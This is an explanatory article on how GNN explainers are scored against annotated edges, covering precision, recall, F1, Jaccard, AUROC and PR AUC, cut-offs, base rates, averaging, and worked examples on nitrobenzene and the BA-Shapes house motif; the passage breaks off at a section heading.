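# Precision, Recall and F1 for Explanations Scored Against Annotated Edges

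## How an explanation is compared with annotated edges

A graph neural network takes a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges, as its input. Its predictions come without reasons, so researchers have built explainers, which are methods that score or select the edges responsible for a given prediction. Some datasets include annotations of the edges that should explain each label, and an explainer's output can be compared with them. Precision is the share of returned edges that are annotated, recall is the share of annotated edges that are returned, and F1 combines the two into a single score.

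### From a molecule to a prediction

Nitrobenzene is a small molecule with a ring of six carbon atoms, one of which is attached to a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens). With the hydrogens left out, its graph has nine nodes (the atoms) and nine edges (the bonds): six in the ring, one from carbon to nitrogen, and two from nitrogen to oxygen.

Each atom starts with a short list of numbers, a vector, that encodes its element. The network then revises these vectors layer by layer through message passing. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, break a layer into three operations. Every atom receives a message from each of its neighbours, computed from the two atoms' current vectors. It aggregates the messages, for instance by adding them up. An update function then combines the result with the atom's own vector:

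new vector of v = UPDATE(old vector of v, AGGREGATE(messages to v from all its neighbours))

Training sets the weights in these functions. In nitrobenzene, the carbon attached to the nitro group receives information about the nitrogen in the first layer and about the oxygens, which are two bonds away, in the second. After L layers, an atom's vector can include information from anywhere within L bonds of the atom, but no further.

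After the last layer, a pooling step merges all the atom vectors into one vector for the molecule, and a classifier turns that vector into a probability for each class, such as mutagenic (able to cause genetic mutations) or not. This is called graph classification because the whole graph gets one label. Other tasks label each node, and the explanation for a node's label concerns the edges around that node.

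An edge matters in a message-passing network because messages travel along it. Calling a bond responsible for a prediction means that the prediction depends on the messages that passed through that bond.

### Edge scores and cut-offs

The target model is the trained network whose prediction is being explained. Most explainers give every edge of the input graph a score for its importance to that prediction. Gradient-based explainers derive the score from the prediction's sensitivity to small changes in the input. Others alter the graph and track how the output changes. GNNExplainer, a widely used method from 2019, searches for a mask that weakens as many edges as possible while keeping the prediction the same. The mask assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1. In a molecule, messages run both ways along a bond, but the bond needs only one score, so *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026)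 ties the two directions together.

Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, call methods of this kind post-hoc because they work on a trained network with fixed weights. The survey distinguishes these methods from networks that output their own explanations.

Scores are not yet an explanation. A cut-off has to decide which edges are in and which are out, and the edges that pass form the explanation. The number or share of edges that the cut-off allows is the budget. There is no standard choice:

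- Luo and colleagues keep the 30% of edges with the highest scores. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, keep 25%.
- Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, give GNNExplainer a budget of 15 edges for every molecule. Their own method, CF², instead keeps each edge whose mask value exceeds 0.5, so the size of its explanations varies.
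- Many studies keep exactly as many edges as the annotation contains, according to Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. That requires knowing the size of the right answer in advance, which Tan and colleagues describe as strong prior knowledge.

Edge scores can also be evaluated without a threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen annotated edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen unannotated edge. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) prefer it in *B-XAIC Dataset* because a good threshold is hard to find. But AUROC only measures how well the scores rank the edges, and someone who wants to look at an explanation still needs a set of edges. Precision, recall and F1 measure how well that set matches the annotation.

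### Where annotated edges come from

Annotated edges are the edges that a dataset marks as the correct explanation. The literature often calls them ground truth. They come mainly from two sources.

One source of annotated edges is artificial graphs. A researcher generates a random graph, attaches a small fixed shape called a motif, and makes the label depend on the motif. In the dataset BA-2Motifs, each of 1,000 graphs contains either a five-node shape resembling a house or a ring of five nodes, and the motif fully determines the label, as *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) notes. *MotifExplainer* (2022) counts edges inside the motif as positive and edges outside it as negative. The drawback is that these graphs look little like the ones people care about.

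Other annotations come from chemistry. In the Benzene dataset, the task is to decide whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and the annotated edges are the bonds of that ring. A computer can determine both the label and the annotation from the molecule's structure, so there is little to dispute about either.

Mutagenicity is harder because the labels come from laboratory tests and the annotations from chemists' views about what caused the results. The best-known dataset has 4,337 molecules, and researchers have annotated it in different ways. Luo and colleagues mark nitro and amino groups. Agarwal and colleagues use five groups and keep only the 1,768 molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of those groups. Tan and colleagues reject the amino group because it needs activation by enzymes to become fully mutagenic, and the dataset covers only studies without that activation.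 The one pattern they accept is again nitrobenzene, a benzene ring with a nitro group.

Tan and colleagues count 2,401 mutagenic molecules, of which only 448 contain the pattern. Another 83 molecules contain it but are not mutagenic. They kept only the 2,301 molecules that either contain the pattern and are mutagenic or lack it and are not. This filter makes the annotation correct for the remaining molecules, but it replaces the chemists' question with an easier one.

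Two newer projects try to use real molecules without this guesswork. B-XAIC, a benchmark by Proszewska and colleagues, contains 50,000 drug-like molecules and seven tasks whose labels follow explicit structural rules, such as whether the molecule has more than four rings. Fontanesi and colleagues automatically search existing molecular datasets for substructures that separate the classes, then keep the graphs in which a given substructure does so. They have produced 15 datasets so far, and their code can generate more than 2,000 others.

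All these procedures identify edges that are associated with the label, without using a target model, which need not exist when the annotation is finished.

### The evaluation pipeline

Fontanesi and colleagues describe the usual evaluation in four steps:

1. Choose or generate a dataset with annotated explanations.
2. Train a graph neural network on the classification task until it is highly accurate on test graphs. This becomes the target model.
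3. Give the target model and the test graphs to the explainer, which returns importance scores for each graph.
4. Measure how well those scores, or the explanations cut from them, match the annotation.

The second step matters because a target model that cannot do the task cannot be expected to rely on the annotated edges, so a mismatch in step four would not be evidence against the explainer. Luo and colleagues therefore report the accuracy of their target models, which ranges from 91.84% to 100% over eight chemical tasks, and take this as assurance that they are testing explanations and not the failures of a classifier. High accuracy rules out a model that guesses, but it does not establish which edges the model uses, since several features of a graph may predict the label equally well.

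### Precision, recall and F1

Once the cut-off has fixed the explanation, every edge of the graph falls into one of four cells:

| | Annotated | Not annotated |
|---|---|---|
| In the explanation | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not in the explanation | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

With TP, FP and FN standing for the number of edges in each cell, the three measures are:

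precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the explanation's edges that are annotated, and recall is the share of the annotated edges that the explanation contains. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. If precision is 1 and recall is 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is 0.18.

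None of these formulas includes true negatives, which can hide large differences between explainers. The base rate, the share of a graph's edges that are annotated, is often low, so an explainer gets many true negatives just by leaving most edges out. Tan and colleagues also computed accuracy, the share of all edges correctly included or left out, on their filtered mutagenicity data. It was 96.96% for GNNExplainer and 96.91% for CF-GNNExplainer, although GNNExplainer recovered 85.17% of the annotated edges and CF-GNNExplainer only 39.46%.

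Metric names vary between papers, so it helps to check each paper's formula. Li and colleagues define "accuracy" as the number of annotated edges in the explanation divided by the size of the explanation, which is precision. Agarwal and colleagues report the Jaccard index, TP / (TP + FP + FN), and call it graph explanation accuracy. For a single explanation and a single annotation, the Jaccard index equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it is lower than F1 for any partial match but ranks explanations in the same order.

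Studies usually report mean scores over many graphs, and the mean of the F1 scores differs from the F1 calculated from mean precision and mean recall. For GNNExplainer on the filtered molecules, Tan and colleagues report a precision of 59.71%, a recall of 85.17% and an F1 of 68.85%. Calculating F1 from that precision and recall would give 70.2%.

Some graphs have no annotated edges. If the task is to detect boron and the molecule has none, for example, no bond explains the answer better than any other. Recall and AUROC are undefined for these graphs because TP + FN is zero. Proszewska and colleagues score them with a different test, which checks that no atom or bond has an outlying score.

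### Agreement and faithfulness

Precision, recall and F1 measure agreement, which is how well an explanation matches the annotated edges, regardless of what the target model does. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the target model computes. Many papers call agreement "plausibility", which Li and colleagues describe as how convincing an explanation is to people. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) ties plausibility to a concept that "an accurate GNN is expected to have learned", but a GNN may be accurate without having learned that concept.

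There is no list of the edges a trained model really used against which to check an explanation, a problem that *Zorro* (2021) calls the ground-truth dilemma. Researchers fall back on fidelity tests. A fidelity test removes the explanation's edges from the graph, or keeps only those edges, and records how the target model's prediction changes. An explanation is sufficient if it alone preserves the prediction. It is necessary if removing it changes the prediction. Li and colleagues measure the effect of removal as a drop in probability:

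fidelity = P(predicted class | whole graph) − P(predicted class | graph without the explanation)

Tan and colleagues illustrate sufficiency and necessity with a molecule that a target model classes as mutagenic. An explanation containing the nitrobenzene structure and some bonds from other carbon rings is sufficient, but the extra bonds are not needed. Three bonds whose removal breaks up the nitrobenzene structure are necessary, but they leave out much of that structure. The whole molecule is trivially sufficient but explains nothing. *GInX-Eval* (2023) points out that fidelity tests can also be unreliable, because a graph with missing edges may look unlike anything in the model's training data.

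How well an explanation agrees with the annotated edges can differ completely from how faithfully it describes the model. Suppose that in a training set every molecule with a nitro group also has a chlorine atom, and no other molecule does. A target model could reach perfect accuracy by detecting chlorine. If the annotation marks the nitro group, an explainer that correctly returns the carbon–chlorine bond gets a precision of zero, while one that returns the nitro group gets a perfect score even though the model doesn't use that group.

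Agarwal and colleagues raise this objection in general terms. Several rationales may yield the correct label, but the model may have learned only one of them, and it is then incorrect to compare its explanation with a different one. *QGShap* (2025) describes the opposite risk, that fidelity can stay high when an explainer gives its top score to the wrong nodes, an error that overlap with the annotation exposes. That is a fair point if the target model uses the annotated part of the graph. If it does not, the nodes counted as wrong may be the ones the model relies on.

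Proszewska and colleagues argue that agreement and faithfulness should coincide where labels follow explicit rules, once the correct rule is recovered. This is the most favorable case for scoring against annotations, which is why so much effort goes into clean datasets and accurate target models. But the model must still have learned that rule rather than a substitute that gives the same labels. *BAGEL* (2022) instead uses plausibility to grade the target model, by how close its decision process, as revealed by the explanations, comes to human reasoning. This assumes the explanations are faithful, whereas grading the explainer assumes the model relies on the annotated edges. A single F1 score cannot check both assumptions, and a low score does not show which one failed.

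## One molecule scored by hand

Suppose a molecule has 40 edges, of which 6 are annotated. Let m be the number of edges in the graph, g the number of annotated edges, k the number of edges in an explanation, and t the number of edges that the explanation and the annotation share. Then TP = t, TP + FP = k and TP + FN = g, so the three measures simplify to:

precision = t / k

recall = t / g

F1 = 2t / (k + g)

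Three explainers return 3, 6 and 12 edges for this molecule. The last row of the table gives the scores for the whole graph, treated as if it were an explanation.

| Explanation | k | t | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Medium | 6 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Large | 12 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Whole graph | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.261 |

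The first three explanations have the same F1, but a chemist would learn different things from them. The small one contains half of the annotated edges and no others, while the large one contains all of the annotated edges plus six more.

The original form of F1 makes the tie easier to understand. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, a chapter of a textbook on document search, measured error as E = 1 − F1. In the unweighted case, E is the number of items that belong to only one of the two sets, divided by the sum of the sets' sizes. The small explanation misses three edges, which gives 3/9. The medium one misses two and adds two, which gives 4/12, and the large one adds six, which gives 6/18. E counts missing and extra edges equally, and larger sets can contain more errors for the same score.

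Such ties are common. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, give an example with 1,000 objects in which two classifiers both have an F1 of 0.769. One has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, and the other has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933. They advise researchers never to report F1 without precision and recall.

### Adding edges

Suppose the three explanations are the top 3, 6 and 12 edges of a single ranking. Each larger explanation keeps every edge of the smaller ones, so t cannot fall, and since g is fixed, recall cannot fall either. Recall can fall if the explainer runs a new search for each budget, because the larger explanation may lack an annotated edge that the smaller one contained.

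Adding edges to an explanation can raise or lower its precision. If we add *a* edges and *b* of them are annotated, precision changes from *t*/*k* to (*t* + *b*)/(*k* + *a*). It falls exactly when *b*/*a* is less than *t*/*k*, that is, when the new edges are less precise than the existing ones. Going from 3 edges to 6 adds one annotated edge and two others. The new edges have a precision of 1/3, which is below the previous precision of 1, so precision falls to 4/6.

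F1 can withstand worse additions. Suppose the next edge has probability q of being annotated. Adding it raises the expected F1 if

2(t + q) / (k + 1 + g) > 2t / (k + g)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves q(k + g) > t, or

q > t / (k + g) = F1 / 2

An added edge raises the expected F1 only if its chance of being annotated exceeds half the current F1. In the example, F1 is 0.667, so the threshold is one third. One of the three edges added in the first step is annotated, and so are two of the six added in the second. Both batches are exactly at the threshold, so F1 does not change.

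Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when scores are calibrated, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is half of the maximum F1. Calibrated means that each score equals the fraction of items with that score that are positive, so 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are positive. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result in a few lines by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

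Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the best cut-off is never above 0.5. It also depends on the other edges. An edge with a 40% chance of being annotated belongs in the explanation if the best achievable F1 is 0.7, but not if it is 0.9. Explainers' scores are generally not calibrated probabilities of annotation, since they describe an edge's importance to the target model's prediction, so the rule cannot be applied directly to a GNNExplainer mask, for example. The rule does show that tuning a cut-off for F1 can bring in edges that are probably not annotated.

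### Limits set by the budget

An explanation cannot contain more annotated edges than it has edges, or more than the graph has. So t is at most the smaller of k and g, and

recall ≤ k / g

precision ≤ g / k

with 1 as the upper limit in either case. The highest possible F1 is 2 × min(k, g) / (k + g).

Recall cannot exceed 0.5 with three edges, and precision cannot exceed 0.5 with twelve, so the highest possible F1 with either budget is 0.667. The small and large explanations both reach it. The medium explanation could have reached an F1 of 1 but includes two unannotated edges. An F1 under a fixed budget therefore means little without the highest F1 possible under that budget.

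Dividing recall by precision gives another useful relation:

recall / precision = (t / g) / (t / k) = k / g

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, points out that the ratio of precision to recall is a ratio of set sizes. A reader can therefore recover the size of an explanation from its published scores, provided t is not zero. For any explainer or graph, a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 mean that the explanation has twice as many edges as the annotation.

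The ratio is only a rough guide for scores averaged over many graphs. Tan and colleagues' average scores for GNNExplainer give a ratio of 1.43, while their budget of 15 edges against the nine bonds of nitrobenzene would give 1.67. The difference could come from averaging, or from molecules with a second nitro group, which have a larger annotation.

If k = g, all three measures equal t/g. Studies that keep exactly as many edges as the annotation contains, which Li and colleagues describe as common, therefore get the same score on all three. Even when k differs from g, explainers that return the same number of edges for the same graph rank in the same order on all three measures, because only t can vary.

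Christen and colleagues recommend comparing methods at equal sizes for a more theoretical reason. F1 can be rewritten as an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = w × recall + (1 − w) × precision, where w = g / (k + g)

The weight on recall is 0.667 for the small explanation, 0.5 for the medium one and 0.333 for the large one. Christen and colleagues object to weights that depend on the output of the method being evaluated, which they compare to measuring with an elastic ruler. They argue that the problem should determine the relative importance of precision and recall.

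The objection depends on reading F1 as a weighted average. F1 can also be read as the overlap between two sets, which is calculated by the same rule for every explanation. Comparisons are still easier to interpret when explanations are the same size, but they then can't test whether an explainer can determine how many edges matter.

### Random selection and the base rate

An explainer that picks k edges at random will find kg/m annotated edges on average. Its expected scores are:

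precision = g / m

recall = k / m

F1 = 2kg / (m(k + g))

For this molecule, an explainer with no information has an expected precision of 0.15, the base rate, however many edges it returns. Its expected F1 is 0.10 for 3 edges, 0.15 for 6, 0.20 for 12 and 0.26 for all 40. Expected F1 keeps rising with the number of edges, so the explainer maximizes it by returning all of them. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any uninformative classifier and consider the behavior undesirable when positives are rare.

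The F1 of the whole graph is 2g/(m + g), which depends only on the base rate. If 20 of the 40 edges were annotated, the whole graph would have an F1 of 0.667, as high as the three explanations in the table. Powers found the same problem in language processing. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always labels it a noun has 100% recall and 90% precision. He reports that developers commonly raised the F1 of their systems by replacing principled methods with such guesses.

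For this reason, scores from datasets with different base rates are not directly comparable. The large explanation contains all the annotated edges and 6 of the 34 others, or 17.6%. If an explainer had the same two rates on a graph where half the edges were annotated, its precision would be 0.85 instead of 0.5, and its F1 would be 0.92. Van Rijsbergen similarly noted that equal scores on two document collections may satisfy a user equally well, but they don't show which system is better at finding relevant documents.

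Powers prefers informedness, which is recall minus the share of unannotated edges that the explanation contains. It is zero for the whole graph, and its expected value is zero for a random selection of any size. The small, medium and large explanations score 0.5, 0.61 and 0.82, which breaks the tie. Missing an annotated edge lowers the score by 1/6, while including an unannotated one lowers it by only 1/34, so informedness favors large explanations when the base rate is low. Someone who wants a short explanation may reasonably disagree with that ordering. Reporting the random baseline next to precision, recall and F1 accounts for guessing without imposing those penalties.

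### Edges correctly left out

None of the three measures uses the number of true negatives, m − k − g + t. If the molecule had 400 edges instead of 40, with the same annotation and the same large explanation, the explainer would have correctly left out 388 edges rather than 28, but precision, recall and F1 would not change.

Powers lists this among seven flaws of F1. Christen and colleagues agree that it matters in many classification problems. In cancer screening, for instance, it matters to healthy patients that the test clears them. They consider F1 suitable only when the negative class is of no interest. Document search meets that condition because a collection contains a huge and often unknown number of irrelevant documents, and adding more should not improve a search engine's score.

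The number of edges is known, so the bonds absent from an explanation can be counted, but the count is of little use to a reader and can be misleading. On the 40-edge molecule, the large explanation has an accuracy of 0.85. An explanation with no edges has the same accuracy, because it correctly leaves out 34 edges. Their F1 scores are 0.667 and 0, respectively.

*BetaExplainer* (Sloneker, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. The paper compares its method, which learns a probability distribution for the importance of each edge, with GNNExplainer and the search-based explainer SubgraphX on simulated gene networks. The three methods had similar accuracy, yet the SubgraphX explanations the researchers examined contained no edges.

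The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells and is less easily inflated than accuracy. For the three explanations it is 0.68, 0.61 and 0.64. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall as true negatives approach infinity* (2023) shows that the MCC converges to the square root of precision times recall as true negatives grow without limit. For the large explanation this limit is 0.707, and the MCC rises from 0.64 with 40 edges to 0.70 with 400. The MCC therefore adds almost nothing to precision and recall on large graphs with small annotations, though the difference is still noticeable on a small molecule.

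### Weighting precision and recall

F1 treats precision and recall symmetrically. Van Rijsbergen's general version has a parameter β for users who attach "β times as much importance to recall as precision":

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall) = (1 + β²)t / (k + β²g)

Setting β to 2 favors recall, and setting it to 0.5 favors precision.

| Explanation | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
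|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| Medium | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Large | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Whole graph | 0.181 | 0.261 | 0.469 |

When precision and recall are equal, a small gain in recall changes Fβ by β² times as much as an equal gain in precision. F2 therefore gives recall four times the influence of precision, which is more than the description of β suggests. The two have equal influence when recall is β times precision. By the size identity, the explanation then has β times as many edges as the annotation.

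The appropriate β depends on what happens to the edges next. In *MaSCoD*, Nakada, Nishiura and Splichal (2026) use language models to propose causal graphs for later checking. Checkers can remove an extra edge but may never examine an omitted one, so the paper evaluates recall directly and reads it together with the false-positive rate. Precision matters more if every edge leads to an expensive laboratory experiment. Sloneker and colleagues write that researchers working on gene interactions need few false positives, and conclude that BetaExplainer offers the better balance. But on the gene data, GNNExplainer, which returned only two edges, may have had higher precision, while BetaExplainer had much higher recall. The need for few false positives favors a β below 1 and does not support their conclusion.

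Using the harmonic mean is a choice. Van Rijsbergen acknowledged that there is no absolute sense in which one pair of precision and recall values is better than another. He based his argument on a plausible user who would give up one unit of precision for one of recall but would not make the same trade a second time. Christen and colleagues reply that other averages, including the geometric mean, also fit this user. On the example molecule, the geometric mean is 0.707 for the small and large explanations and 0.667 for the medium one, so the three-way tie in F1 is partly due to the choice of mean.

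Christen and colleagues also complain that F1, unlike precision and recall, does not estimate any real property of a classifier. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗*, answer this complaint by converting F1 to the Jaccard index. Substituting 2t/(k + g) for F1 in F1 / (2 − F1) gives:

J = t / (k + g − t)

The denominator counts the edges in the explanation, the annotation or both. For the three explanations, J is 3/6, 4/8 and 6/12, so in each case half of those edges are in both sets. This is easier to interpret than an F1 of 0.667, but the three explanations are still tied.

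### Averaging over several graphs

There are several ways to combine the results for many graphs into one number. Two small graphs are enough to make them diverge:

| | k | g | t | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Graph B | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.267 |
| Mean of the two graphs | | | | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.467 |
| All edges pooled | 9 | 12 | 4 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.381 |

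Averaging per graph gives both graphs equal weight. Pooling adds up the counts first, so graph B gets more weight because its annotation is larger. A third method computes F1 from the mean precision and mean recall, which gives 0.514 here. The explanations are the same in all three calculations.

The example also shows that averaged scores can mislead about explanation size. The explanations contain 9 edges in total and the annotations contain 12, a ratio of 0.75. Pooled recall divided by pooled precision gives this ratio, but mean recall divided by mean precision gives 1.33, which wrongly suggests that the explanations are larger than the annotations.

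Van Rijsbergen already distinguished pooling from averaging per query, calling them micro-evaluation and macro-evaluation. Many papers do not say which they use. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* describes an informal survey of dozens of articles that computed F1 or AUROC under cross-validation, where the test data come in several parts. The articles used different methods, and most did not specify theirs.

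Powers goes further, calling averages of F1 meaningless because each score has a different denominator. That seems too strict for explanations. If every graph should count equally, a mean F1 per graph measures how well an explainer matches the annotation on a typical graph. Van Rijsbergen's advice to show the distribution alongside the average is more practical, particularly when a few large graphs score differently from the rest.

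F1 and the Jaccard index can rank explainers differently once they are averaged over graphs. Suppose one explainer has F1 scores of 1 and 0 on two graphs, and another has 0.6 on both. The second has the higher mean F1 (0.6 against 0.5), but the first has the higher mean Jaccard index (0.5 against 0.43), so two papers with identical explanations could favor different explainers if they reported different metrics.

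### Empty sets and missing edges

If an explainer returns no edges although some are annotated, recall is 0 but precision is 0/0. Christen and colleagues define 0/0 as 0 for convenience. Lipton and colleagues note that the harmonic-mean formula for F1 is undefined whenever the explainer returns no correct edges, while the formula based on counts still gives a value. For an empty explanation of the example molecule, the count formula gives 0/(0 + 6) = 0.

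A graph without annotated edges causes more problems, and not only for recall. If the explainer returns any edges, its precision and F1 are 0. If it returns none, even the count formula becomes 0/0. One could score this as 1, because the two sets are identical, or leave the graph out. The software of Agarwal and colleagues adds one billionth to the denominator of the Jaccard index to avoid dividing by zero, and Sloneker and colleagues follow them. Two empty sets then score 0, even though they match.

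Suppose half the graphs in a test set have no annotated edges, an explainer correctly returns nothing for them, and its mean F1 on the other half is 0.6. Scoring the empty cases as 0 gives an overall mean of 0.3. Leaving them out gives 0.6, and scoring them as 1 gives 0.8.

The annotation may also contain edges that the explainer could not have returned. Sloneker and colleagues encountered this with their simulated gene data. The simulator provided the true network of interactions among 100 genes, but the target model received a graph that connected genes whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.35, and some true interactions were missing from it. They therefore count false negatives in two ways, once including the missing edges and once including only edges in the input graph.

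Suppose there are ten true interactions, six of them in the input graph, and an explanation contains six edges, four of them true. Precision is 0.667 whether or not the four interactions missing from the graph count as false negatives. If they do count, recall is 4/10 and F1 is 0.5, and no explainer could achieve a recall above 0.6. If they don't, recall and F1 are both 0.667. In Sloneker and colleagues' experiment, excluding the missing edges greatly increased the F1 scores, but BetaExplainer still scored higher than the other two methods. The higher scores measure how well the explainers chose among the edges they were given, while the lower scores also reflect the true edges missing from the correlation graph.

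## The house motif and the choice of cut-off

Many studies of explainers use BA-Shapes, an artificial dataset that Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues built to test their method in *GNNExplainer* (2019). It is a single graph of 700 nodes. They grew its 300-node base at random by the Barabási–Albert method, in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many edges. They then attached 80 copies of a five-node house to random nodes of the base and added random edges as noise, one for every ten nodes.

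A house is a square with a triangle on top. It has six edges: two for the roof, two walls, a floor, and a beam between the roof and the walls. The target model must label each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. The nodes carry no information of their own, so the model can only tell them apart by their connections. For a node in a house, the annotation is that house's six edges.

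Those edges are a tiny fraction of the ones a three-layer target model can use, which are all the edges within three steps of the node. An average neighborhood of this kind has 1,106 edges according to *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) and about 739 according to *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022). The base rate is therefore roughly 0.5% to 0.8%, compared with 15% for the molecule scored by hand.

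### How GNNExplainer learns a mask

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the neighborhood that leaves the target model as certain as possible of its prediction. Ying and colleagues express this aim as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | graph = S)

Y is the predicted label and S is a candidate set of edges. H is entropy, which is zero when the model assigns all its probability to one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The target model's weights are fixed, so H(Y) is constant, and maximizing the mutual information means minimizing the uncertainty that remains when the model receives only S.

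Trying every S is impossible, because a neighborhood with m edges has 2^m subsets. GNNExplainer searches gradually instead:

1. It gives each edge a number and converts that number to a mask value between 0 and 1.
2. It multiplies each edge by its mask value, so that a low value weakens the messages along the edge, and runs the target model on the weakened graph.
3. It computes a loss, −log P(predicted class | weakened graph), and adds penalties. One penalty is 0.005 times the sum of the mask values, which favors small explanations. Another favors values close to 0 or 1.
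4. It adjusts the mask values by gradient descent to reduce the loss, then returns to step 2. Ying and colleagues run 100 to 300 rounds for each prediction.
5. It drops the edges with low mask values and keeps the connected piece that contains the explained node.

The size penalty adds 0.005 to the loss for each edge kept in full. If the model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.95, and the other penalties are ignored, removing one edge completely lowers the total loss as long as the probability falls by less than about half a percentage point. No term in the loss refers to the house, so any match with the annotation has to come from the target model's behavior or from the layout of the graph.

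GNNExplainer repeats this search for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, a small neural network that scores edges for all predictions. For each edge, it takes the target model's vectors for the edge's two ends and for the node being explained, and outputs a score. It learns from many predictions at once, with much the same objective as GNNExplainer. After training, it can explain a new prediction without another search, and in the paper's tests it was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

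### Several measures called accuracy

Ying and colleagues scored GNNExplainer by treating explanation as edge classification, with the annotation as the correct labels and the mask values as prediction scores. They called the result "explanation accuracy" and reported that GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average.

This description fits a measure of ranking. Luo, Cheng and colleagues followed the same procedure and named their measure AUC, the area under the ROC curve, but described improvements in it as "accuracy gains". Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: A Taxonomic Survey*, also report ROC AUC under the name accuracy. Other papers use the word for quite different quantities:

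| Source | Meaning of "accuracy" |
|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | ROC AUC |
| Li and colleagues | Precision |
| Tan and colleagues | Share of all edges correctly included or left out |
| *Zorro* | Share of all nodes correctly included or left out |
| Lucic and colleagues | Share of explanations that contain only edges inside motifs |

The definition by Lucic and colleagues is the strictest, since a single edge outside the motifs makes an explanation incorrect. Their results suggest that they computed a less strict measure. On BA-Shapes, their random baseline removes 503 edges on average but has an accuracy of 0.17. A six-edge house cannot contain an explanation of that size, so 0.17 is more likely the average share of removed edges that lie inside houses, which is a form of precision.

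These differences make published numbers hard to compare. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.925 and an accuracy of 0.729 for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes. Lucic and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.24 when it returns six edges. They report an accuracy of 0.96 for their own method, CF-GNNExplainer, but Tan and colleagues measured its precision at 67.19% and its recall at 54.11% on the same dataset. The target models and settings also differed, so the different definitions may not explain the whole gap.

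*BAGEL* argues against using the word "accurate" at all, since agreement does not guarantee faithfulness. It uses F1 for explanations that are sets and the area under the precision-recall curve for explanations that are scores.

### Why unannotated edges flatter ROC AUC

An ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for each cut-off in a ranking of edges. The false-positive rate is the share of unannotated edges that the explanation contains. The area under the curve, called ROC AUC or AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

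The area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) is roughly the average precision at the points where the ranking reaches an annotated edge. A random ranking has a PR AUC close to the base rate.

Suppose a neighborhood has 1,106 edges, and the six edges of the house are annotated. An explainer ranks 22 unannotated edges first and the six annotated edges next. Those 22 edges are 2% of the 1,100 unannotated edges, so each annotated edge outranks the other 98% and ROC AUC is 0.98. But the top six edges include none from the house, so precision, recall and F1 at that cut-off are all 0. Precision is 1/23 at the first annotated edge and rises to 6/28 at the last, which makes PR AUC about 0.13.

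ROC AUC is high here because of the 1,078 unannotated edges at the bottom of the ranking. If the graph had only 40 edges, the same 22 mistakes would be 65% of the unannotated edges, and ROC AUC would be 0.35. PR AUC would still be 0.13, because edges ranked below the last annotated one do not affect it.

ROC AUC is still a correct measure of ranking, and its random baseline does not depend on the base rate. PR AUC has a random baseline that changes with the base rate, so its values are harder to compare across datasets. However, PR AUC better reflects the quality of the first few edges in the ranking, which are the ones the user of an explanation sees.

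In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) made this objection to the early evaluations and tested GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached. The table shows their average results, except for the last column, which is calculated here from recall at 20 edges and the size of the house.

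| Explained nodes | ROC AUC | PR AUC | Recall, 6 edges | Recall, 20 edges | Precision, 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Middle of house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Bottom of house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Ring in Tree-Cycles | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 | – |

For the middle nodes, ROC AUC exceeds PR AUC by 47 percentage points. The gap is only 16 points for the rings in Tree-Cycles. Neighborhoods there are much smaller, averaging 19 edges according to Lucic and colleagues, so they contain few unannotated edges to raise ROC AUC.

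### From 6 edges to 20

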